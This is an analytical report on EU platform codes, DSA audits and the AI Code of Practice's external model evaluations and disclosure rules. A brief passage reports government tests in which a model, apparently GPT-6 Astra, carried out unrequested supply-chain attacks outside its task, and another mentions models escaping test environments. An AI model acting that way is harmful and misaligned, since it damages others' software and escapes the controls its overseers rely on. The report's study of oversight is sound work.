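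Twitter left the 2022 code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, announced the exit, and Twitter does not appear to have given a reason. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, conceded that the code was voluntary but warned that the EU would scrutinise Twitter's compliance with the law "vigorously and urgently", as Interface recounts. By November 2025 no other platform had left the code altogether.

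Twitter's exit from the disinformation code did not break any rule of the DSA. The company's extra duties as a very large platform did not start until the end of August. The code was also not yet a code of conduct under the DSA, so a DSA auditor had no commitments to check, and leaving was not the kind of refusal that recital 104 describes.

The Commission endorsed the disinformation code as a DSA code in February 2025, and it took effect in that form on 1 July. The conversion gave the remaining signatories a reason to reconsider their commitments, and several companies withdrew from some of them before it took effect. Interface names YouTube, Google and Microsoft among those that gave up commitments on fact-checking.

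According to Interface, they mainly argued that the conversion would expose them to legal risks because of the yearly audit. Google also objected to the measure itself, arguing in a January 2025 letter to the Commission that building fact-checks into its search results and YouTube videos would not be appropriate or effective for its services.

Interface does not accept the argument about legal risk, because the platforms had helped write the existing measures and, by dropping them, must rely on new ones they have yet to prove adequate under the DSA. It also suggests a political motive, since technology executives had grown closer to the US administration, which was hostile to the DSA, and could please it by withdrawing.

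The companies' concern is more reasonable than Interface allows. An auditor can criticise a platform for missing a commitment even if the DSA did not require the measure, and the platform must publish the audit report. A platform that withdraws from the commitment avoids this criticism. It still has to reduce the risks of disinformation under Article 35, but that duty is much vaguer and harder to breach.

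The audit can therefore encourage platforms to promise less. Suppose a platform has made 40 commitments and keeps 30 of them. If it withdraws from the 10 it has broken, its auditor could find next year that it keeps every commitment, although nothing on the platform has improved. Interface warns of this problem and wants auditors to consider how much a platform has committed to.

### Meta refuses the AI Code and xAI signs one chapter

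The final AI Code came out on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. UGGC Avocats report that Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act.

The second complaint has some basis, since the Act itself requires neither a decision on whether to proceed with a model nor a report to the AI Office before release. But the Code has to be more specific than the Act to be useful, and a provider that considers a measure excessive can propose another. Uncertainty is a weaker reason to refuse the Code, because a company that relies on "alternative adequate means" has even less guidance.

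OpenAI and Google signed the Code. The Decoder's *Google and xAI sign EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that OpenAI saw the Code as a practical way to meet the EU's rules and expand in the region. But Google was concerned that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. It objected to departures from EU copyright law, delays in approval and requirements that might expose trade secrets.

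Musk's company xAI chose on 31 July to sign only the safety and security chapter. According to The Decoder, it supported the part that promotes AI safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright provisions as "clearly over-reach". The Commission responded that xAI would have to show by other means how it complied with the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

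The signature commits xAI to the Code's procedure for assessing Grok, including the four specified risks, but not to its measures on copyright or on documentation for downstream providers. xAI must therefore write a safety framework and send the AI Office a Model Report. X, also a Musk company, is outside the disinformation code and so has no audited commitments on disinformation.

Twenty-six companies responded to the first invitation to sign the Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States and smaller European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still named Meta and Chinese AI companies as notable non-signatories. The main change that year was that the law no longer let the Commission give the Code general validity, so Meta no longer risked having to follow the text it had rejected.

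### What refusal has cost so far

Twitter, now X, faced the scrutiny that Jourová had promised. In December 2023 the Commission opened proceedings against it, partly over its measures against information manipulation. But those proceedings are based on duties that apply to every very large platform. The later fine of €120 million concerned paid verification badges, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not X's decision to leave the code. Interface wrote in November 2025 that leaving had so far had no consequence under the DSA.

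What users lose when a platform leaves a code is also hard to measure. Interface finds little evidence on whether codes change how platforms behave. During monitoring of the hate speech code, removals of reported content improved, then levelled off and eventually declined. Signatories of the disinformation code took on more commitments over time, but data on results stayed patchy and differed from platform to platform.

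Signatories of the disinformation code must report twice a year on what they have done, so outsiders lose information when a platform leaves. The reports are limited because they consist of the companies' own statements, but they let researchers compare several platforms on the same questions.

Refusing the AI Code carried little legal risk for Meta in the first year, because the Commission could not yet enforce the duties for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to ask Meta how it complies by other means, and to fine it if those means are inadequate. The disadvantage of refusing therefore depends on how closely the Commission examines non-signatories. If it asks them no more questions than it asks signatories, Meta will have avoided the Code's detailed procedures with almost no disadvantage.

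The Commission said that during the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they did not immediately carry out every commitment. Meta and the signatories were both fairly safe from enforcement until August 2026, so it is hard to tell from that year whether the incentive to sign works. Judging by the number of signatures, companies seem to have expected it to work.

### Who influenced the drafting

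Companies and other stakeholders write DSA codes themselves, with the Commission's encouragement. For the AI Code, the AI Office appointed 13 unpaid independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting. Developers commented on the text, but the experts did not need their consent and adopted some rules that many participants opposed.

The AI Office received 427 consultation submissions before the first draft, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. The chairs then produced three drafts, with written comments and meetings after each. Members of the European Parliament joined discussions at every stage, while national authorities had almost no influence because most were not yet operating.

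Civil society groups complained that the process favoured the companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, objected in 2025 that model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs. Other participants relied mainly on written comments and on four plenary meetings where few could speak, although they could ask the chairs for separate talks. Interface also criticises the drafting of the DSA codes as opaque and notes that large platforms have far more staff and money for such negotiations than civil society groups.

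The providers' special position has a basis in Article 56 of the AI Act, under which the AI Office may invite providers to "participate in" drawing up a code, whereas civil society organisations, academics and other experts may "support the process". There are also practical reasons for it, since the companies know most about their models and only they can sign. But the same reasons give them leverage, because a code that no leading developer signed would have embarrassed the Commission.

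Industry gave almost the opposite account. Meta, Google and xAI all complained that the Code went too far, which suggests that they did not control the drafting. Members of Parliament who had led the work on the Act acknowledged "intense lobbying" and geopolitical tension but concluded that the final Code kept the core protections.

The Commission's influence on the Code gets less attention. The AI Office chose the chairs, gave them legal advice and organised the consultation. The second draft contained a box in which the Office suggested that its own guidelines, rather than the Code, might be the place to explain what "systemic risk" means. The Commission then assessed whether the finished Code was adequate, and it now enforces the Act. Interface criticises this combination of roles under the DSA, where the Commission helps set up codes and later judges how well they work.

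### Did the threat of exit weaken the texts?

The companies could withdraw from the disinformation code's commitment on fact-checking without changing the text. Their withdrawals weakened the code by reducing its coverage. Anyone can see this reduction by comparing the commitments a company made in 2022 with those it kept in 2025.

If the AI Code was weakened, it must have happened during the drafting, and the evidence is circumstantial. The final Code has none of the performance indicators that the second draft attached to its measures. Its safety chapter has ten commitments for providers of systemic-risk models, down from 16 in the third draft. The target for engineering hours spent on safety tests was removed, and discrimination is no longer among the risks that signatories must always assess.

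These changes are consistent with pressure from companies that might otherwise have refused to sign, but there are other possible explanations. The drafters may have reduced the number of commitments by combining them, and the chairs had their own reasons for concentrating on the most advanced capabilities. The record may not become much clearer for some time, because the chairs signed a confidentiality declaration that prevents them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission.

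The signatures also suggest that companies influenced the Code without being able to dictate it. Meta did not sign despite the concessions, and xAI accepted the safety chapter but rejected the other two. Neither would have happened if the drafters had weakened the Code until every company was satisfied.

If the companies had together blocked the Code during drafting, the Commission could have written common rules itself, and those might have been stricter. As a group, the companies therefore had good reason to accept a tolerable text, even though any one of them could refuse it. The DSA gives the Commission no similar power to replace a failed code with binding rules, so platforms risk less by abandoning a code together.

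When the AI Code comes up for review, the companies will be able to bargain again, knowing that the Commission can no longer extend a code to those who refuse it. The Commission can still threaten common rules if a revised code is inadequate. But if the code is adequate and several leading developers decline to sign it, the Commission could enforce only the Act's general duties against them.

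## Having the assessment checked by outsiders

A company that assesses its own risks has reasons to find them small. The DSA therefore requires every very large platform to undergo an independent audit each year. The AI Act has no such requirement, but signatories of the AI Code must normally let outside experts test their models.

### How a DSA audit works

The provider chooses the auditor and pays for the work. Article 37 of the DSA tries to keep the two apart. The auditor may not have sold the provider other services on the audited matters in the previous 12 months, audit the same provider for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. The Commission set out the procedure in a delegated regulation, which Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, describes in detail:

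1. The provider and the auditor agree in writing on the duties to examine, the auditor's access and the timetable.
2. The provider hands over its risk analyses, its internal controls and the benchmarks by which it judges its own compliance. It must also open its data, algorithmic systems, staff and premises to the auditor.
3. The auditor chooses its methods and samples, and the provider may not interfere with the sampling.
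4. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty with "reasonable" assurance, which means a high but not absolute level of certainty.
5. The auditor combines these conclusions into an overall opinion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.
6. The provider answers any recommendations in its audit implementation report. It can reject one if it explains why and shows how else it will fix the problem.

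Under the European Commission's regulation, each audit should cover a period that starts no later than the end of the previous period, so that there are no gaps.

A conclusion of "positive with comments" is supposed to mean that the platform complies but could improve. In practice, the difference between this and a negative conclusion is small. Sullivan (2025), in *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement*, cites Wikipedia's first auditor, who gave this conclusion on risk mitigation but added that the problems might have justified a negative one if the Commission had already established an audit practice.

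### What the auditors concluded

According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), 18 of the 19 audit reports in the first round, published in late 2024, contained negative conclusions. The exception was Wikipedia's. For the second round, KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 19 negative overall opinions among 23 platforms. Stripchat received a positive opinion, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. KPMG audits TikTok, so its analysis covers some of its own work.

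These totals make compliance look worse than the auditors found it. Of their conclusions on individual duties, 79% were positive and 6% negative in the second round, compared with 72% and 11% in the first. The totals look worse because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If each audit covered 60 duties and each duty had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, only about 2% of platforms (0.94^60) would avoid a negative opinion.

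The overall opinion is also hard to compare between platforms or years. In the second round, X received no negative conclusion on any duty, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission was investigating X over so many of those duties. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of negative conclusions of any platform, with the same auditor. An outsider can't easily tell whether Wikipedia's compliance got worse or its auditor got stricter.

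The conclusions on individual duties are more informative. KPMG's figures for the second round show a large difference between a duty that auditors can measure and the duties on systemic risk:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people what happened to content they reported (Art. 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks (Art. 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
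| Consider the factors that influence them (Art. 34(2)) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Mitigate them (Art. 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

An auditor can check compliance with Article 16(5) by sampling reports and counting how many people received a proper answer, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a platform has done enough to protect civic discourse. Platforms may be better at assessing risk than at sending notices, but the auditors' methods suggest another explanation for the audit results.

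### Paper audits

The main criticism is that auditors check whether a platform has a documented process, not whether the process reduces risk. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly looked only at procedure when they assessed compliance with Articles 34 and 35. Three auditors, for example, recommended clearer internal policies on when to assess a new function before launch, but did not say whether the platform should have assessed any particular function it had already launched.

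In its audit of YouTube, EY inspected the scoring criteria, thresholds and reasoning behind the platform's risk ratings. It also checked that the recommender system's documentation and code matched YouTube's public description of the main parameters. These checks can show that YouTube followed its own method and described its system accurately. But Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found no sign that EY had questioned the criteria or made its own judgement of the risks. A platform that consistently rated a serious risk as minor could therefore pass such an audit.

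In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give "any form of assurance" on the design, operation and monitoring of the algorithmic systems. Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn. Such a disclaimer removes much of the value of an outside check, because Article 34 requires providers to examine their recommender systems. The delegated regulation requires auditors to test algorithms only if they still have "reasonable doubts" after their other checks. Holznagel argues that research, journalism and whistleblowers have given auditors plenty of reason to doubt.

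The platform can also end up setting the standard it is audited against. In its contract with Meta, EY agreed not to give opinions on how to interpret the law, and left Meta to define ambiguous terms. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, and Meta decided that for Facebook this meant at least seven violations in a year. Holznagel found no instance in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. Zornetta cites the criticism that companies can in effect supply the "answer key" for their own audit. The audit reports are also hard to compare, even on narrow questions. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* finds significant variation in how auditors of eight platforms documented the duty to let influencers label paid posts.

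Limited testing can miss faults that an ordinary user would notice. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaigners complained that this option did not stay selected on Facebook and Instagram. EY's reports did not mention the problem.

### A stricter auditor and what happened next

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, went further. X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, and it treated this policy only as a safeguard. FTI objected that the policy could also create risk, because the posts remain available, and said X should have assessed both effects. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but did not give it to FTI. FTI gave X negative conclusions under Articles 34(2) and 35(1), the only negative conclusions any platform received on its risk duties in that round.

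This finding is much more useful than a request for better paperwork because it identifies a risk X had not considered. But FTI mostly criticised X's analysis and did not establish how much harm the borderline posts caused.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might interpret the law differently. For the second round it hired BDO. BDO's *Independent Service Auditor's Report* (2025) reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation, although FTI had reached critical ones. Albert asks whether platforms have already captured the audit system if they can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one.

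The danger is real, but changing auditors does not always help the client. KPMG audited AliExpress in the first round, but by 2026 the company was paying FTI to do it. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace as "very low". FTI concluded that the company had not shown its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products to be effective enough. Pornhub, which also paid FTI for its audit, was found non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, and FTI rejected its reasons for refusing to verify the age of all visitors.

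### The auditors' reply

Auditors can fairly say that they asked for better standards. During the Commission's consultation on the delegated regulation, several large firms warned that if auditors had to define their own criteria, the results would be hard to compare and the auditors' independence might suffer. The Commission left the criteria open anyway, so companies and auditors had to improvise. Sullivan, who runs the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry body, notes that auditors normally apply objective criteria written by someone else.

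Holznagel thinks the DSA itself is the criterion. He argues that an auditor assessing compliance must say what the law requires, even if another auditor would disagree, just as lower courts sometimes disagree. He has the better reading of Article 37. The delegated regulation also asks auditors to analyse whether mitigation measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", which they cannot do from a process chart. But an accounting firm has no special authority to decide how much political hostility a recommender system may cause. The Commission could help by publishing minimum tests for each type of platform, while leaving auditors free to go beyond them.

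Auditors have a weaker justification for declining to judge compliance with duties when the Commission is investigating it. The European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms, advised its members to withhold conclusions in many of these cases because the Commission might hold important evidence that the auditors had not seen. In the 2026 round, Deloitte gave no conclusion on seven of the duties it audited at the online shop Shein, and KPMG declined to judge several of TikTok's, including its duty to protect minors.

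Article 37 contains no exception for investigations. An auditor could give a conclusion based on the evidence it has and warn that the Commission may know more, as FTI's work on X suggests. Albert suspects that auditors also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Their caution is understandable, but it removes outside scrutiny where the Commission already suspects a problem. An investigation can last for years, and any court case afterwards could prolong the gap.

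### External evaluation under the AI Code

The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* reported that the first draft of the AI Code called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, by the AI Office or other outsiders. The final text requires each signatory to arrange external evaluations for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests.

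In the Code's appendix, Samwald and colleagues require evaluators to have expertise in both the risk and model testing, maintain adequate information security, and commit to protecting confidential information. The signatory must give them enough access, information and time, for example 20 business days for most evaluations. The signatory may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and the model's answers without permission, since it could otherwise use them to prepare later models for the test.

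The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises what adequate access can include: the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators who see only the finished product may not be able to tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter is hiding it. With the less restricted version, they can test the ability and the filter separately.

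The Code allows a signatory to do without external evaluators if the model is at least as safe as another that already counts as safe, or if the signatory cannot find qualified evaluators. Each exception applies to one systemic risk at a time.

### Using the exceptions

Suppose a company has released a large model after a full assessment under the Code and now wants to release a smaller version. To skip the external evaluation for cyber offence, it must show three things. The new model must score no higher than the old one, or only negligibly higher, on up-to-date benchmarks for that risk. The company must have no reason to expect materially different ways for the harm to occur. And it must know of no difference in the models' design, abilities, tools or safeguards that would make the new one riskier.

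The company must also know the older model well enough to make this comparison, so it will usually choose one of its own. If the small model is worse at hacking but better at biology, the company can use the exception for cyber offence but still needs outsiders to test for biological risks. If the company also gives the small model access to a programming environment that the large one did not have, the exception may not apply to cyber offence either.

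This is a sensible way to save scarce experts for new dangers. Its weakness is that if both models score close to perfect on the benchmark, the company could mistake equal scores for equal risk. The requirement to use up-to-date benchmarks should prevent this, but the company runs the comparison itself.

Suppose the company wants to release a new flagship model on 1 July and needs an evaluator for biological weapons. It must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If one applicant lacks secure facilities, another has never tested a model, and nobody else qualifies, the company can proceed without an external evaluation. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company barely within its own risk limit should therefore add safeguards or wait.

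A company could deter qualified evaluators by offering very little time or insisting on a veto over publication, then claim that it found none. A search on such terms should not count, because the Code requires adequate time and access. It is less clear what happens if a qualified evaluator is available only after the planned release date. The company might treat this as a failure to find anyone, while the AI Office might reply that the company should have searched earlier or delayed the release.

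In its Model Report, the company must include any available reports by its external evaluators and explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used none, it must state which of the two exceptions applies and why. The AI Office can then question a weak justification, although the model may already be on the market by then.

### What each kind of check can reach

| | DSA audit | External evaluation under the AI Code |
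|---|---|---|
| Who selects the outsider | The platform's provider | The model's provider |
| When | Every year | As part of a full risk assessment, unless an exception applies |
| Scope | All due diligence duties and any code commitments | Individual systemic risks |
| Main evidence | Documents, internal controls and samples | Tests of the model |
| Result | A conclusion on each duty | Findings about what the model can or will do |
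| Response | Implementation report within a month | Signatory considers the findings when it decides whether the risk is acceptable |

By testing a model, an external evaluator can discover that it can write working attack code, which no review of documents could reveal. But the evaluator will not normally check whether the company reports incidents on time or follows its own Framework. A DSA auditor must examine the equivalent duties even when nobody suspects a problem. Neither check can replace the other, and model providers have no legal duty to arrange a broader audit like the DSA's.

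The quality of an evaluation also depends on what the company lets outsiders see. Developers have often given evaluators limited access, which makes the tests less rigorous. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had unusually good access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

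In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others rely on. Nobody had asked it to do so, and the targets were outside its assigned task. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%. With the classifiers on, the institute might have learned much less about the model's own tendencies, but because they were off, the result does not measure how often the public version would do this. The findings came out on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra, so the first organisations to get access could not read them beforehand. The institute also has no powers under the AI Act.

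Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, offer a reason why independent evidence matters more than the amount of documentation. In their economic model, an AI developer meets the visible requirements and then chooses how much to spend on reducing harm. Short of removing the harm completely, its choice is

mitigation = (penalty ÷ cost of mitigation) × (H + Δ)

H is the developer's exposure to penalties through evidence that it and its customers produce, and Δ is the additional exposure that independent audits create. In an example with invented numbers, the probability of harm is 60% without mitigation. Without independent audits, it falls to 37% if customers cannot easily switch to another developer and to 27% if switching is easier. With easier switching and strong independent audits, it falls to zero, and the audits alone would be enough in this example.

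The example does not measure a real audit system, and Burnat and Davidson present no data, but their distinction applies well to the DSA. An auditor who accepts the platform's definitions and reviews its documents adds little to Δ, even if the report is long. An evaluator who tests a model with its safeguards removed adds more, but only for the risks tested.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026).

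Evaluators embedded in a company could watch training, internal use and the decisions that follow a bad test, which the Code's external evaluators miss if they arrive a few weeks before release, when the model is nearly finished. An embedded team might have noticed the summer's escapes from test environments sooner. But, as with the DSA, people who depend on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it. The evaluators' independence will depend on who can dismiss them, whether they can publish without permission, and whether they can take a concern directly to a regulator.

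On 29 September, both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a White House accord. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It includes companies that had not made the September pledge, among them Meta, which has refused the AI Code. But an auditor of internal controls could do much the same work as the DSA's auditors, without testing a model.

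The pledges and the accord do not change a company's duties in the EU, but they could affect how the AI Office applies the Code. If qualified evaluators already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, either company would struggle to claim that it could not find one for a risk within those evaluators' expertise.

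## Deciding what to publish

Auditors and evaluators see much more of a company's risk assessment than the public does. A very large platform must eventually publish its assessment, with some passages removed. A model provider sends its Model Report to the AI Office and largely decides how much the public sees.

### What a platform may black out

Article 42 of the DSA lets a provider remove information from its published reports if publishing it might reveal confidential information about the provider or its users, create significant security vulnerabilities, undermine public security, or harm users. The provider must still send the complete reports to its national regulator and the Commission, with its reasons for the removals (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*).

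The European Commission interprets these grounds narrowly. A provider should mark every removal visibly, for example with a black bar, so readers can see how much is missing. It can't declare a whole report confidential. To withhold a passage as confidential, it must meet three conditions from EU case law: few people know the information, publishing it could cause serious harm, and the interest in hiding it deserves protection when weighed against the public interest in publication. The Commission may treat an unjustified removal as an infringement of the DSA.

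Suppose a platform's tests show that its filter misses most hate speech in one language. Few people know this, and advertisers might leave if they found out, so the platform may meet the first two conditions. It would probably fail the third, because a company has a weak claim to keep its advertisers by hiding a failure. A better argument would be that publication could harm users, since people might post more hate speech in that language once they knew the filter missed most of it.

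A platform might also try to publish very little in the first place. A joint statement by civil society groups, published by the digital rights organisation CDT (2024), concedes that the DSA does not explicitly require platforms to publish the entire risk assessment. Article 42 refers to a report on its results. But the Commission says published reports must be "as complete as possible".

### Fourteen months from assessment to publication

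The Commission received X's first risk assessment report on 14 September 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*. X's auditor finished its audit in August 2024, and X published a redacted version of the assessment on 27 November, the last day allowed and 440 days after the Commission received the report. By then the Commission had been investigating X for eleven months, partly because of that report, and X's second yearly assessment was already due.

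The Commission links publication of the risk assessment to the audit so that the public can compare them. But it expects platforms to publish their latest assessment, even if the auditor has not yet examined it. A Commission representative had to clarify this during the first round, as DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* recounts. Publishing the latest assessment reduces the delay to about three months in an ordinary year, but readers get it alongside an audit of the previous year.

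The Commission's reading also means that a platform need not publish its first assessment, although the Commission encourages it to. For ChatGPT, whose extra duties begin in January 2027, the first audit would be due in January 2028, and OpenAI would have to publish by about April. It could then publish its 2028 assessment without publishing its first. The Commission has not been consistent on this point, since in October 2024 it told the Ombudsman that X would have to publish its 2023 report.

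A journalist asked the Commission for X's report less than two weeks after it arrived. The Commission refused without examining which parts were sensitive. It relied on a "general presumption" against disclosure, which EU courts allow for merger and State aid files, arguing that releasing the report would harm X's commercial interests and the investigation. It later added that public reactions might interfere with the auditors' work, and that companies would cooperate less if they could not trust it with their information.

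The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, rejected these arguments. The DSA requires platforms to publish their reports even during an investigation, so a report cannot be entirely secret. Platforms also have a legal duty to cooperate with the Commission, which can fine them if they do not. The Commission did not accept her recommendation to assess the report individually, and replied that scrutinising a platform's compliance was a private interest. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) confirmed in May that the refusal was maladministration, a finding that does not bind the Commission.

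The Ombudsman had the better argument. In an earlier reply, which she published, the Commission had called publication "a central pillar" of transparency under the DSA. It also told her that it had not contested any of the information X withheld, although the journalist complained that X had blacked out "key parts". If the Commission always refuses requests for the full text, outsiders have little chance of finding out whether a platform's redactions are justified.

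### Confidentiality under the AI Act

The AI Act does not require providers to publish their systemic risk assessments. Information that providers supply under Article 55 is subject to Article 78, which requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, intellectual property, public security and the effectiveness of investigations. Article 78 restricts what the authorities may disclose, so a provider can still publish its own Model Report.

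A journalist who asked the Commission for a Model Report would have a weaker case than the one who asked for X's assessment, because the Ombudsman relied mainly on the DSA's duty to publish, which has no counterpart for Model Reports. The journalist could still argue that not every page is sensitive, but the Commission could reply, with more justification than in X's case, that the law treats these documents like merger files.

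The AI Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, but only where "necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the safeguards and the risk assessment results. Signatories may remove details that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary for a model that is considered at least as safe as one already assessed. The Code sets no deadline for publication.

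A company could argue that publication is not "necessary" because the AI Office and the external evaluators already have the information they need. But under the Code, publication can be necessary to "assess" a risk, and a signatory has finished its own assessment by the time it has results to summarise. "Assess" must therefore cover assessment by other people, including independent researchers. On this reading, most new flagship models would need a public summary. However, the signatory makes the first decision, and the AI Office would have to challenge a company that published nothing.

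The Code's transparency chapter adds little. It recommends publishing a model's documentation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* leaves the additional documentation for systemic-risk models to the safety chapter, so the recommendation does not cover it.

### System cards as a substitute

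The AI Code doesn't prescribe a title or format for the summaries, so a signatory can publish one separately or treat its system card as the summary. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell which signatories have carried out the commitment. A signatory that has published no summary may have ignored the commitment or concluded that none was necessary.

System cards can contain far more than the Code's summary requires. They often include test results, descriptions of safeguards and outside evaluators' findings. Companies usually publish them when they release a model, so customers can read them before building products on it.

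But companies began publishing system cards voluntarily, and they have sometimes published them late or not at all. In spring 2025, Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks after it first made the model available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. Both cases predate the AI Code. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

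System cards also lack the DSA's visible redactions, so if an AI developer leaves out a test that went badly, readers may never suspect that the test took place. The AI Act doesn't require the developer to explain the omission to a regulator. The AI Office can compare the card with the Model Report, but it must keep the report's confidential parts secret. A developer could improve on this simply by listing in the card every evaluation in the Model Report and marking those whose results it has withheld.

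### What would help an attacker

Companies have good reasons for keeping some information secret. A criminal could use a detailed account of how testers bypassed a model's safeguards. Competitors could copy an expensive training method. Staff might write less frankly about a weakness if they expected the public to read it. But these reasons apply to particular passages, and companies can also use them to hide information that is merely embarrassing. The table gives a rough way to tell information that companies have good reason to withhold from information that would only embarrass them.

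| Information | Main danger of publishing it | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that bypass a model's safeguards | Attackers can use them immediately | Withhold until fixed, but disclose the type of weakness |
| Test questions about making weapons | They may help attackers, and developers could train models on the answers | Withhold the questions and publish the scores |
| Signals a platform uses to detect fraud | Fraudsters can avoid them | Withhold the signals and publish the amount of fraud |
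| Details of a training method | Competitors can copy it | Withhold unless readers need them to understand a risk |
| Whether a model reached a dangerous capability threshold | Mostly embarrassment | Publish |
| How long outside evaluators had, and what they could not test | Embarrassment | Publish |

Some information is useful both to people who would exploit a weakness and to people who would press for a fix. If a platform reveals that few of its moderators speak a language, people who spread hate speech may take advantage. The EU legislature accepted that danger by requiring very large platforms, in Article 42 of the Digital Services Act, to publish the number of moderators for each official EU language. Speakers of the language and their governments can then demand more moderators. The case for secrecy is stronger when nobody can fix the weakness quickly, as with a flaw in a model whose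 weights can be downloaded.

The main argument for disclosure is that outsiders notice what a company and its regulator miss. CDT's statement says that publication lets outsiders check that an assessment is "more than merely a 'tick box' exercise". Because X had to publish its reports, Vergnolle could establish that they contained no assessment of Grok. If a Model Report did not address discrimination, only the AI Office and the company might know.

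Publishing reports also lets readers compare companies and see when one tested for a risk that another ignored. This becomes harder if old reports disappear. The European Commission warns in its index of platforms' transparency reports that not all services keep their earlier ones online.

The European Ombudsman points out that disclosure helps users decide whether a service is safe and informs the debate about new rules. Disclosure may not make people trust a company more, since an honest report can contain bad news. But a company that publishes only good results may look trustworthy without giving readers much reason to trust it.

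### Researchers' access to data

Published reports cover what a company chose to examine. When platforms submitted their first assessments, the Mozilla Foundation warned that regulators and the public would have to trust the platforms' own accounts until the details of data access were settled. Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers check those accounts by requesting data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and view counts. With a regulator's approval, they can also obtain internal data to study systemic risks or the measures against them.

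Access to internal data works roughly as follows:

1. The researcher applies to a national regulator, showing that the project is independent of commercial interests, needs the data and can protect it.
2. The regulator in the platform's country of establishment decides whether to approve the researcher and sends the platform a request.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it lacks the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must then propose another way to answer the researcher's question.
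4. The researcher makes the results available to the public free of charge.

This route opened only in October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules came into force. Access to public data has also caused frequent disputes. Jóźwiak reported in 2024 that most of the Commission's first seven proceedings concerned it. It was also one reason the Commission fined X in December 2025.

The AI Act gives researchers no equivalent right. The closest substitute is the free model access that signatories of the AI Code offer independent evaluators. But the signatory chooses which applicants get access, whereas a regulator does so under the DSA. Evaluators can also use model access to test whether a model will help with a cyberattack, but they cannot see how many people have asked for such help or how often the safeguards failed. To find that out, researchers would need the provider's usage logs, which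 contain private conversations and might have to stay in a secure facility.

### The regulators' yearly overview

National regulators and the Commission also read the platforms' reports and summarise them in the yearly overview of the European Board for Digital Services. The first overview came out on 18 November 2025, about nine months later than Jóźwiak had expected.

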